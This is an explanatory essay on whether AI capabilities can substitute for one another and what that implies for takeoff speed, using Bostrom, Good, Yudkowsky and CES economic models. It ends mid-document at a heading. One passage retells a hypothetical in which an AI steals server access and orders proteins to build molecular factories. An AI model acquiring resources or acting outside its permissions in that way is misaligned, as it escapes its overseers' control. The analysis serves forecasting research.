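# Substitutability of cognitive capabilities and the path-of-least-resistance argument about AI takeoff

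## What does it mean for one mental capability to replace another?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long that period would last, partly because they disagree about whether one mental ability can replace another. Writing, proving theorems and planning look like separate skills. If a machine that is extremely good at one of them could use it in place of the others, a forecaster would only need to ask how hard it is to improve the easiest skill. Otherwise, the skill that is hardest to improve might hold back the rest.

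### Takeoff and its speed

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that the two definitions can give different answers when capabilities jump inside a laboratory before anyone uses them outside it. Whether one capability can replace another bears most directly on Bostrom's measure, which concerns the growth of ability itself. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also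 stresses that progress can be very fast and still continuous.

The case for a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's machine has every ability at once by definition, but real systems get better at some things sooner than at others. His argument leaves open what happens to this cycle of improvement when a machine excels at mathematical proof, for example, but is mediocre at planning experiments.

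Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even a machine that could do all of AI R&D (the research and engineering that produces better AI systems) might not set off Good's explosion. Ideas may become harder to find, or progress may be limited by a bottleneck, an input that nothing else can replace. By their rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, raised the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. In a note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the same researchers examined the possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and skills too specific to transfer to other work. They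 did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Another sceptic, François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, has conjectured that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, according to the blog Noahpinion. Some who expect bottlenecks to persist think a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates R&D and AI far beyond human level. Sarma and colleagues write that critics of this view answer that highly capable systems could "route around" the obstacles. This assumes that something can replace whatever is missing.

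### What counts as a capability

A capability is how well a system performs one kind of mental task. Writing means producing text that serves its purpose for a reader. Proof means searching for a chain of valid steps that establishes a mathematical claim, and planning means choosing a series of actions that leads to a goal. A system may be better at one of these than at another. Computing power, data and time are inputs to capabilities, not capabilities themselves, but the same questions about replacement apply to them.

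Capability levels can differ widely between people and machines. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the human brain runs many different algorithms, only some of which are better than their AI counterparts. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no person can do. In her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner says she expects AI capabilities to stay extremely uneven. The newsletter Philosophical Multicore expresses less confidence that any particular gap will last, since many of the most impressive abilities of current systems are in areas where AI was close to useless five years earlier. These views are compatible because existing gaps may close one by one while new ones open on harder tasks.

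Many models of takeoff use a single number for capability. Cunningham and colleagues start with one number, then split it into a narrow capability that helps to improve algorithms and a broad one that affects the wider economy. In this version of the model, only the narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so it can accelerate while the broad one lags, a difference that a single number cannot represent.

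A claim that capabilities can replace one another means little until someone specifies which ones. How finely to divide the mind is partly a matter of choice, since even a long proof and a good essay both need a plan. If proof in algebra and proof in geometry count as separate capabilities, replacement between them looks easy, but replacement between proof as a whole and running a hospital looks much harder.

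### Three senses of substitution

"Replace" has at least three meanings here: one capability may compensate for another, stand in for it, or build it.

Compensation happens when two capabilities contribute to the same result, so more of one can make up for less of the other. A student with a poor mark in mathematics and an excellent one in history can still reach a good average because both marks count toward it, even though her skill in history doesn't help her do mathematics. In chess, the blog Second Thoughts contrasts the human player's feel for strategic patterns with the computer's capacity to explore thousands of lines of play. A program that judges positions more crudely can still win if it searches far enough ahead. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant makes a similar point about experiments: a researcher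 can lower the error rate by running more trials, so greater speed can produce what looks like higher quality.

Standing in is a more direct kind of replacement, in which one capability does the other's task. This involves some overhead, which is the extra work of doing a task with a capability not made for it. Someone who can add but never learned to multiply can still get the right answer to 24 times 37 by adding up twenty-four 37s, though this is tedious. Similarly, a program that finds proofs can be used for planning. A programmer describes a warehouse and the moves open to a robot as axioms, then has the program try to prove that some series of moves brings a given crate to the door. A proof that spells out the series contains the plan. The overhead is the work of translating the problem into axioms, plus a search that may take far longer than a purpose-made planner would need.

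The extreme case of one capability replacing another is a person imitating a computer. A Turing machine is a very simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation, and a person with pencil and paper can follow its steps. In principle, then, a person can solve every problem that a computer can, only very slowly. Participants in the reading group raised two objections. One participant said that people make too many mistakes, and another replied that a procedure with enough built-in checking could tolerate a steady error rate of 5%. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the person must also find the right procedure. A monkey with an immensely fast computer may want unlimited bananas, but it has no idea what program would get them. An estimate of overhead that counts only the steps of the computation leaves out the work of finding the procedure.

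One capability can replace another indirectly, by building a tool that does the task. A bookkeeper who is slow at sums but good with spreadsheets can set up a spreadsheet that does the sums from then on. Steve Jobs called computers "bicycles for the mind" in this spirit, and *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) gives a formal economic model of tools that enhance mental capabilities. Similarly, an AI system that writes code well but plays chess badly could write a chess program. Something like this already happens in AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files, as part of the company's work on its AI systems.

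Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, the tasks it could do if it could first build whatever other abilities it needs. He describes three kinds of superintelligence: one that is faster than people, one that consists of many cooperating minds, and one that thinks better thoughts. He grants that their direct reach differs, but holds that their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually create the others. This matters for takeoff because two systems with equal indirect reach may still need very different amounts of time to build the abilities they lack.

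One capability can replace another in one of the three senses but not in a different one. Writing does not compensate for an inability to prove theorems, because good prose doesn't make an invalid proof valid. But if code counts as writing, a system that writes excellent code might build a theorem prover. Using one capability as a stand-in for another also takes extra work every time, whereas building the missing capability takes most of the effort at the start, followed by a wait until it works.

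### Substitutes, complements and the degrees between them

Mental capabilities can be substitutes or complements, terms that economists developed for ordinary goods and factories. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with butter and margarine in a cake. They are complements if a result requires both, so that a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. For example, a second tent pole is no use to a camper without canvas.

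The same two capabilities can be substitutes in one job and complements in a larger one. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, it can replace a human picker there, and ten robots can replace ten pickers. But if the owner wants every apple picked, the robot and the person are complements, because someone still has to climb to get the high apples.

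The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures where a pair of inputs falls between the two extremes. Suppose someone removes one input bit by bit and adds enough of the other to keep the result the same. When σ is high, each further bit removed requires only slightly more of the other input than the last. When σ is low, the required amount rises steeply, and when σ is zero, no amount of the other input can compensate. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can raise the result to any level, even if the other is missing altogether. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result, however much of the other is available. All of this assumes that σ stays the same as the amounts change.

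This σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how fast the benefit of adding more of one input fades as that input grows relative to the others. It is easy to confuse with the plain elasticities in the work of Cunningham and colleagues, which measure how much one input helps at present, as the percentage by which an output changes when that input alone grows by one per cent.

### The strongest capability or the weakest

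The two extremes in this debate are simple models. In one, the strongest capability determines the performance of the whole system, as in a quiz team where any member may answer and the best-informed one usually does. In the other, the weakest capability determines it, as in a convoy that travels at the speed of its slowest ship.

A hypothetical system scores 9 at writing, 5 at planning and 2 at proof. In the first picture, it performs at level 9. Improving its writing would raise that level, but lifting proof from 2 to 4 would change nothing. In the second picture, it performs at level 2, and further gains in writing don't help until proof catches up. The two pictures therefore disagree about which capability to improve and which past trend a forecaster should extrapolate.

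The weakest-link picture corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of zero. In the opposite picture, the strongest capability alone sets the level of performance. It isn't enough for capabilities to compensate for one another, because then they add up, and a weak one still contributes its share to the total. The strongest must be able to do the others' work with no extra effort, or build them with no effort. Hardly anyone would defend either picture in its pure form. Cunningham and colleagues work through a case that starts near the middle and moves toward the weakest link. Suppose that training an AI system involves two necessary processes that initially use equal amounts of compute. If AI reduces the compute needed for one process to almost nothing, the total falls by about half. The other process then accounts for nearly all of the remaining compute, so further improvements to the first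 barely reduce the total.

### "At the extremes"

Among people, strength in one capability often doesn't seem to make up for weakness in another. A good writer cannot replace a mathematician, and a thousand good writers would not do much better. On the view that capabilities are substitutes "at the extremes", this is true of people but stops holding far above the human range. A system vastly better than any human at one task might find a way round its weakness at another, even though a talented person could not.

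One reason to take substitution seriously is that inefficiency matters less when a system has spare capacity. Suppose using one ability in place of another takes a thousand times the normal effort. A one-day task would then take a person almost three years, which is usually impractical. A system that works ten thousand times faster would finish it in a tenth of a day. Greater skill may also let a system build the ability it lacks, if there is a threshold below which it cannot do so at all.

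The AGI Friday newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees may beat humans at a few very specific mental tasks, but humans irrigate deserts and have driven a car on the moon, and at some point the chimpanzee's advantages stop mattering. This analogy supports the idea that a system can be powerful despite some weaknesses. It is weaker support for the idea that a single strength is enough, because humans outdo chimpanzees at nearly everything.

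The claim in its broadest form also has clear counterexamples. Computers have been far better than any human at multiplication for generations, but this did not enable them to write. Chess programs that beat every grandmaster cannot draft a letter. So the claim can hold only for capabilities broad enough to be used to express other problems or design other tools. Possible examples are proof, planning and writing code.

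With that restriction, the hypothesis to test is that a system far enough above the best humans at one such broad capability can reach a high level at the others, by compensation, standing in or building, quickly enough and with few enough resources that its weaknesses do not slow takeoff much. Ordinary human experience is weak evidence either way, since no person is ten thousand times better than another at proof. Whether the hypothesis holds depends heavily on how the overhead of substitution grows with the size of the task. A faster machine can absorb a constant thousandfold overhead, but an overhead that doubles with every step added to a plan would pass a billionfold within thirty steps.

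## How does the path-of-least-resistance argument run?

The argument from substitution to the speed of takeoff has four steps:

1. Far above the human level, capabilities are substitutes, so a large enough gain in any one of them raises what the system can do overall.
2. Whoever is improving the system puts effort into the route that raises overall capability most for the effort spent.
3. Overall capability therefore grows at least as fast as the easiest route allows.
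4. So a forecaster who knows how fast the easiest route is need not examine the others.

A route is any way of raising capability, such as training a system to prove theorems or buying it more computers.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction from three sources. I. J. Good's 1965 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines singles out one capability as the one that matters. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes where a rational agent's effort goes. Chapter 4 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a way to express how hard each route is. To get from these ideas to the conclusion, someone would have to add the claim that writing, proof and planning can replace one another at high levels.

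### Effort and recalcitrance

Bostrom's model gives "easiest" a fairly exact meaning. As *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post from the online reading group on his book, summarises it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines apply to making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain takes. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. If both double, the rate of improvement stays the same.

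The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone estimates both quantities. The same post gives the example of renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but several measures of technological progress follow almost straight lines through the whole period. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance must have risen along with the funding, but the equation doesn't explain why.

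Bostrom estimates recalcitrance one route at a time. Better public health and diet make people smarter, but with steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are hard to improve, since a vast effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. Hardware may be an easy route for AI because a project can buy more of it. He finds algorithms hard to judge, though their recalcitrance could be very low if everything else is ready and only one insight is missing.

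He expects genetic enhancement to become easier as methods improve and then harder again, but children would still take years to grow up, so a route can require little effort and still be slow. Similarly, in Forethought's models of AI systems that build their successors, capability cannot approach infinity at a fixed date if each cycle of improvement takes a fixed time, however large the improvements become. For takeoff, then, the easiest route has to be the one that gives the most capability per month with the effort available, which may not be the one that requires the least work.

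### What each step contributes

When capabilities can substitute for one another, improving one improves the system overall. Without substitution, working only on the easiest capability produces a lopsided system, such as one that proves theorems brilliantly but cannot plan an experiment. A sensible developer would then work on planning, however hard it was to improve, because getting better at proofs would no longer help. Developers who put effort where it yields most will therefore work on the easiest capability only if capabilities are substitutes, and on the scarcest one if they are complements.

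The argument needs the claim about effort to establish that someone will actually take the easy route. A company might instead spend its budget on better writing because customers pay for it, even if research on proof would have raised overall capability faster. Yudkowsky supports the claim with ordinary economics. An approximately rational agency, which may be a person, firm, machine or well-coordinated group, considers several ways to improve and invests where it expects the highest returns. It also tries to get around obstacles unless its preferences forbid it.

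He contrasts this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi controlled the reaction with rods that absorbed neutrons, and the uranium did not push the rods back out. An agency facing such an obstacle would look for a way past it. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that name one obstacle and assume that everyone will stop there. But it shows only that agents look for a way around, and sometimes there isn't one. They also invest according to expected returns, and many promising research directions have come to nothing.

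The words "at least" in the third step allow for better options than the one a forecaster has examined. Forethought gives a recent example with a model in which AI already does research as well as a person, and improves only its own computational efficiency. Suppose A stands for efficiency and C for the amount of computing power devoted to research. The amount of AI labour is then C × A, because a system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same computers. Efficiency grows at the rate

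dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The number λ is at most 1 and falls as researchers duplicate more of one another's work. The number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With C fixed, growth in the model speeds up without limit if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent of A is 1.2 and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is 0.4 instead, the exponent is 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential.

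Forethought calls this model something of a lower bound, because at every point the AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, and the best plan presumably involves both. This applies the reasoning of the third step to two routes. But Forethought also describes the result as an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. Copying a competent researcher a million times doesn't make any of the copies more competent, so their number puts a lower bound on overall capability only if enough of them can replace a better researcher. The model therefore still needs a premise about substitution.

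The last step makes it easier for a forecaster to show that takeoff could be fast, because finding one fast route is enough. It doesn't make it easier to show that takeoff would be slow. Finding a slow route tells the forecaster very little, because there may be a faster one that nobody has examined.

### From every capability to some capability

Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument for an intelligence explosion uses only its ability to design machines. The argument would work just as well for a machine that far surpassed people at design but was mediocre at poetry.

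A forecast depends heavily on whether fast takeoff requires every route to be easy or only one. Suppose there are five routes, each with an independent 20% chance of being easy. The probability of fast takeoff is about 0.03% if all five must be easy, but about 67% if one is enough. If the routes all depend on the same scarce input, such as computing power, they may all turn out easy or all turn out hard, and the chance that at least one is easy falls towards 20%.

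How much Good's shortcut achieves depends on whether machine design is one capability. An engineer who designs an AI system writes code, plans experiments, interprets the results and decides what to try next. If a machine needs all of these skills, the "some capability" in the argument includes most of the others. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* suggested a narrower starting point. The first program that is good at optimising algorithms could work on its own source code as an abstract task, without knowing anything about the outside world. It could do without many of the skills a human engineer uses. But finding a faster algorithm for the same job is only part of making a system more capable. Someone also has to decide what the new system should be able to do and check that it does it.

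The post gives an example of how little one improvement may contribute. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their working time, so Google's next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, a 10% improvement to all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which a system does most of the work of improving itself. A single capability can bring a system to the crossover only if that capability accounts for most of this work, directly or by replacing other capabilities.

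Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same change from "every" to "some" in discussing AI development. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or the production of chips. All three could operate together, but progress in software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who accepts this has to show only that better software can keep leading to better software on existing chips, not that AI will soon build chip factories.

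The easiest route can also change along the way. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI first rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to more servers. By the time those gains run out, it can predict how proteins fold. It orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, uses them to build molecular factories, and uses the factories to make faster processors. It never has to improve by every means at once. Yudkowsky warns that any such story involves many extra assumptions. One is substitution, meaning that the ability the AI gained from better software and more servers has to carry over to biochemistry.

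### Can the easiest route still be too hard?

Even the best available route may give poor returns. Yudkowsky uses Fermi's nuclear reactor to explain what returns the argument would need. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and k is the number of new ones an average neutron produces. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of only 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. For AI, the corresponding number would be how much further improvement a system can produce with each improvement it receives.

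He describes a pessimistic view on which the corresponding number for AI is below 1. On this view, for most interesting problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes several times more computing power than the last. An AI that invests w units of work then gains only log(w) units of performance. With 1,000 units of work, it gains about 6.908. If it reinvests that gain, it reaches about 6.915, and a further round adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. If this is true of the easiest route, the harder ones would not help, and the first three steps of the argument would lead to a slow takeoff, even though substitution lets the AI choose among routes.

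Yudkowsky sets out an opposing case based on human evolution. Evolving from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as evolving from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more evolution. He calls this version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is also evidence about natural selection, which changed brains as a whole, rather than about engineers who improve one capability at a time.

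The easy routes may also no longer be available by the time a machine reaches human level. Bostrom suggests that such a machine could improve quickly by reading the internet or moving to more hardware. One commenter in the reading group asked why its developers would not have done this earlier, since neither step seems to require human-level intelligence. Another replied that less capable systems might be unable to read at all, so the internet would become useful suddenly, but admitted that this sudden change would itself need explaining. The history of language models supports the first commenter's doubt, since developers trained them on vast amounts of internet text while they were still far below human level at most work.

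Substitution gives a partial answer, because a system that has exhausted one route can move to another. *Superintelligence 6* breaks Bostrom's case for a fairly fast takeoff into ten steps, one of which is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. With many interchangeable routes, overall recalcitrance rises only when the best remaining route is harder than the one before it. The post finds Bostrom's argument unconvincing, but it calls a different step the most controversial, the claim that a high ratio of effort to recalcitrance before the crossover will either cause explosive growth itself or mean that the crossover is close.

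### When an easier route overtakes a harder one

Bostrom also describes how recalcitrance could fall abruptly. A system may have two methods for the same kind of problem and use whichever works better. While the better method improves slowly, so does the system, even if the other method is catching up fast. Once the faster-improving method moves ahead, the system improves at that method's pace.

Suppose a translation service runs every text through two programs and delivers the better result. The older program starts with a score of 60 and gains 2 points a year. The newer one starts at 20 and gains 10.

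| Year | Older program | Newer program | Service as a whole | Gain during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 50 | 66 | 2 |
| 4 | 68 | 60 | 68 | 2 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 2 |
| 6 | 72 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| 7 | 74 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

After year 5 the service improves five times as fast, although each program improves at the same rate as before and the company puts in no more effort. If the company spends 20 units of effort a year in total, the recalcitrance of the service falls from 10 to 2. If customers instead needed both programs to do well, the weaker score would count, and with the same figures the service would improve by 10 points a year until year 5 and by 2 a year afterwards.

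The example also shows that the third step of the argument is slightly too strong. For five years, the service grows more slowly than its easiest route, although its score never falls below that of the newer program. The claim about effort needs a similar correction, because effort reaches the easiest route only if someone is willing to fund progress that does not yet improve the service. In year 3, a manager who looks only at the next year's results would see no benefit from the newer program and might cancel it.

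A commenter in the reading group objected that Bostrom's three reasons do not show that the recalcitrance of AI algorithms might be very low. Two of them, the commenter argued, explain only how an observer could mistake low recalcitrance for high. One is the case of the two methods, and the other is that people may overlook progress in systems that still seem stupid. The third reason is that a last key insight might arrive when everything else is in place. The commenter thought this rarely happens on a large scale and added that one could say the same about any technology.

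The objection is correct about what the translation example proves. The newer program gains 10 points a year by assumption, and taking the maximum does not make it improve quickly. Someone arguing for a fast takeoff still has to find a real method that improves fast and give a reason to expect it to keep doing so after it takes the lead.

The best reply is that a mistake about recalcitrance matters for forecasting. Slow progress by the whole system is often the main evidence against a sudden acceleration. If the system's performance is the maximum of several methods, its slow progress is evidence only about the leading method, and we can learn little from it about one that is still behind. The case therefore weakens an argument for slow takeoff without giving one for fast takeoff. Even this depends on what people measure, because anyone who had scored the newer translation program separately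 would have seen it gain 10 points a year from the start and could have predicted the year it would take over.

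## How substitutable must capabilities be for the argument to hold?

The path-of-least-resistance argument treats capabilities as substitutes, but the degree of substitution can vary. Economists have a standard formula that covers the range from no substitution to perfect substitution. We can use it to calculate how substitutable capabilities must be for the fastest-growing one, rather than the slowest, to determine the overall rate of progress.

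### The constant-elasticity formula

Y = (Σ aᵢ cᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is the system's overall capability. Each cᵢ is the level of one capability, such as writing or proof, and aᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Σ denotes the sum over all capabilities. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one capability makes up for another, and σ is the corresponding elasticity of substitution. The formula raises each level to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ.

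Economists call this the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function and mostly apply it to capital and labour. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, gives the two-input version and allows any ρ below 1 except 0, where 1/ρ is undefined. The Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions* describes three special cases. When ρ is 1, σ is infinite and Y is the weighted average of the levels. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and, in the limit, Y depends only on the lowest level. As ρ approaches 0 from either side, σ approaches 1 and Y approaches the product of the levels, each raised to the power of its weight.

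Suppose a system has three equally weighted capabilities, all at level 1, so Y is also 1. Its developers then raise one to 1,000 and leave the other two at 1.

| σ | ρ | Overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 334 |
| 2 | 0.5 | about 126 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | about 1.5 |
| 0 (no substitution) | minus infinity | 1 |

When σ = 2, for example, the square roots of 1,000, 1 and 1 are about 31.6, 1 and 1. Their average is about 11.2, and the square of that is about 126.

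The differences widen as the strong capability improves further. If it goes from 1,000 to a million, overall capability rises to about 112,000 at σ = 2 but only to 100 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5 it stays at about 1.5, which it could never exceed however strong that one capability became. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes the same ceiling for tasks in an economy. When σ is below 1 and every task but one has infinite output, total output is no larger than the output of the remaining task.

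Perfect substitution is a very strong assumption, because it implies that enough of any weak input can match any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises the usual model of research for adding up researchers as if they differed only in quantity. On that model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The example concerns people, but the same mathematics applies to capabilities.

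### The maximum rule is stronger still

In Bostrom's case of two methods for the same problem, the system performs as well as its better method. Applying this rule to the three capabilities above gives 1,000, about three times what perfect substitution gives. The formula produces results higher than perfect substitution only if ρ is greater than 1. With ρ = 2, overall capability is about 577, and it approaches 1,000 as ρ grows without limit. But σ is then negative and no longer measures substitution in the ordinary sense, which is why the standard versions of the formula restrict ρ to at most 1.

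Under perfect substitution, a developer with six points to distribute over three capabilities gets the same result from levels of 6, 0 and 0 as from 2, 2 and 2. Under the maximum rule, the first system scores 6 and the second only 2, so specialising is an advantage in itself. The maximum rule describes two translation programs working on the same text much better than it describes writing, proof and planning. However, the argument for a fast takeoff doesn't require this much substitutability.

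### Which capability sets the pace

A forecaster of takeoff mostly needs to know how fast Y grows. The formula gives an exact answer. Raising both sides to the power ρ leaves

Y^ρ = Σ aᵢ cᵢ^ρ

Differentiating with respect to time, and then dividing by ρY^ρ, turns this into a statement about growth rates. If gᵢ is the growth rate of capability i, then

growth of Y = Σ wᵢ gᵢ, where wᵢ = aᵢ cᵢ^ρ / Σ aⱼ cⱼ^ρ

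So overall capability grows at a weighted average of the individual growth rates, with each capability's weight proportional to aᵢcᵢ^ρ. When ρ is positive, a capability gains weight as it pulls ahead, and when ρ is negative, it loses weight to those that have fallen behind. At ρ = 0 the weights stay constant. In economics, these weights correspond to shares of income. The Minneapolis Fed notes that wages in the United States have risen ten- or twentyfold while the shares going to labour and capital stayed roughly constant, as one would expect at σ = 1.

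Suppose writing grows at 60% a year, planning at 20% and proof at 10%, all compounding continuously. They start at the same level with equal weights, so overall capability initially grows at 30% a year, whatever σ is.

| σ | Overall growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 52% | 59% |
| 1.1 | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 25% | 21% |
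| 0.5 | 30% | 13% | 11% |

If σ is constant and the capabilities keep growing at different rates, overall growth eventually approaches the rate of the fastest capability (60%) when σ is above 1 and the rate of the slowest (10%) when σ is below 1. In the long run, the argument therefore holds exactly when σ is above 1, because a forecaster can then consider the fastest capability alone. When σ is below 1, the forecaster can consider only the slowest.

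It can take a very long time for the leading capability to dominate growth, though. If two equally weighted capabilities grow at the same rate, one must be 81 times as large as the other to account for 90% of overall growth when σ = 2, and about 31 billion times as large when σ = 1.1. Establishing only that σ is a little above 1 therefore does very little to help forecast the next decade.

Overall capability can grow more slowly than the easiest route for a while, as in the translation example. But when σ is above 1, it never falls below a fixed fraction of the fastest capability. With three equal weights, that fraction is one ninth at σ = 2, so if the fastest capability doubles every four months, overall capability ends up about 13 months behind it. At σ = 1.1, the fraction is 1/177,147 and the delay is nearly six years.

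So far the growth rates were fixed, but developers can move effort from one capability to another. Suppose instead that writing would grow at 60% a year, planning at 20% or proof at 10% if it received the entire budget, and that half the budget gives half the growth. When σ is above 1, developers can spend everything on writing, and overall growth approaches 60%. At σ = 1 they should still spend everything on writing, but it has only a third of the weight, so overall growth is 20%. When σ is below 1, the best long-run plan is to make all three capabilities grow equally fast. Each then grows only 6% a year, with 60% of the budget going to proof, 30% to planning and 10% to writing.

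That is less than the 10% that proof could reach alone. In Bostrom's terms, the recalcitrance of the whole is the sum of the recalcitrances of its parts, not just the recalcitrance of the hardest part. So a forecaster who looks only at the slowest capability makes the same kind of mistake as one who looks only at the fastest, though a smaller one.

Capabilities may also improve through use. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines get better at a task as they accumulate data from doing it, with diminishing returns described by a parameter η. When σ is above 1, capital moves towards the tasks at which machines are already most productive, and those tasks then generate more data and attract still more capital. In the model, automation still keeps spreading to other tasks as long as σ is below 1/η. If η is 0.5, for example, capital favours the strongest tasks when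 σ is between 1 and 2, but automation continues to spread to the rest.

### Why σ may change at extreme levels

The effect of an improvement depends on which capabilities are scarce at the start, so a forecaster cannot predict it from σ alone, even if the value is accurate. In the example with σ = 0.5, raising one capability from 1 without limit increased the total by only half. Suppose the same capability had started at 0.01, with the other two at 1 and σ still at 0.5. Raising it to 1 would have multiplied the total by 34, and raising it without limit would have multiplied it by 51.

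The formula also assumes that σ is the same at every level. There is no strong reason to believe this of mental capabilities, and the idea that they are substitutes "at the extremes" implies that σ changes with level. Such a change can happen when one capability stands in for another by doing its work. Suppose a job needs both proof and planning, with equal weights and σ = 0.5 between the two tasks. The system's own planning is at level 1, but it can also use proof to plan at a hundredth of the normal efficiency, and it can do both at once by running copies of itself.

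| Level of proof | Overall result without standing in | Overall result with standing in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 200 |

An economist who studied this system while proof was at level 10 would hardly notice the second use of proof. The measurements would fit σ = 0.5 fairly well and suggest a ceiling of 2. At level 10,000, the result is a hundred times that ceiling. The planning task is still as necessary as before, but proof has become good enough to do it despite the overhead.

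Jones and Tonetti build their model of automation in a similar way. Tasks are complements, but within each task a machine can replace a worker, and firms use whichever is cheaper. They point out that the elasticity between capital and labour is no longer σ once firms can change which tasks they automate. They estimate that American private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving at the tasks automated by 1950 but had taken over no new ones. The estimate depends on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

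Tadepalli applies the same structure to AI research. AI systems can do a share α of the research tasks, and people do the rest. If computing power were so plentiful that the automated tasks cost nothing, research output could rise to at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the people would produce alone. With no substitution between tasks and 90% of them automated, the limit is 10 times, because the researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth. With σ = 0.61, a value that Tadepalli uses, it is about 370 times. At 99% automated it would be about 134,000 times. A σ below 1 therefore implies a ceiling at each stage of automation but not a permanent one.

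In the model, AI progress can accelerate without more computing power or more researchers only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough and also becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does, because the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. The slower of these two kinds of progress sets the long-run pace. Tadepalli simulated the model over the range of uncertainty in its inputs, assuming that tasks are complements (σ < 1), and found sustained acceleration in 49% of the runs. So complementarity does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. But the result does not support a forecast based on the easiest route alone, since the simulated explosion depends on both kinds of progress.

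Substitution can become harder at the extremes as well. A translator who doesn't know one word on a page can usually guess it from the context. If she doesn't know half the words, too little context remains for her skill at guessing to help. Similarly, better reasoning may make up for a small shortage of experimental data but not for a total lack of it. An estimate from a period when every input was reasonably plentiful would miss this, just as one from the early stage of the proof example would miss the opposite change.

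Capabilities also have no natural unit, so the value of σ depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose one researcher's scores are the squares of another's, so that a system scoring 100 for writing on the first scale scores 10 on the second. If σ is 2 on the first scale, the capabilities are perfect substitutes on the second. The researchers will still agree on whether σ is above or below 1, because squaring a scale changes the size of ρ but not its sign. This makes the threshold more trustworthy than any particular value of σ. But the same reasoning doesn't cover scales of a very different shape, such as an exam mark capped at 100, on which every capability eventually stops growing.

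### How overhead grows

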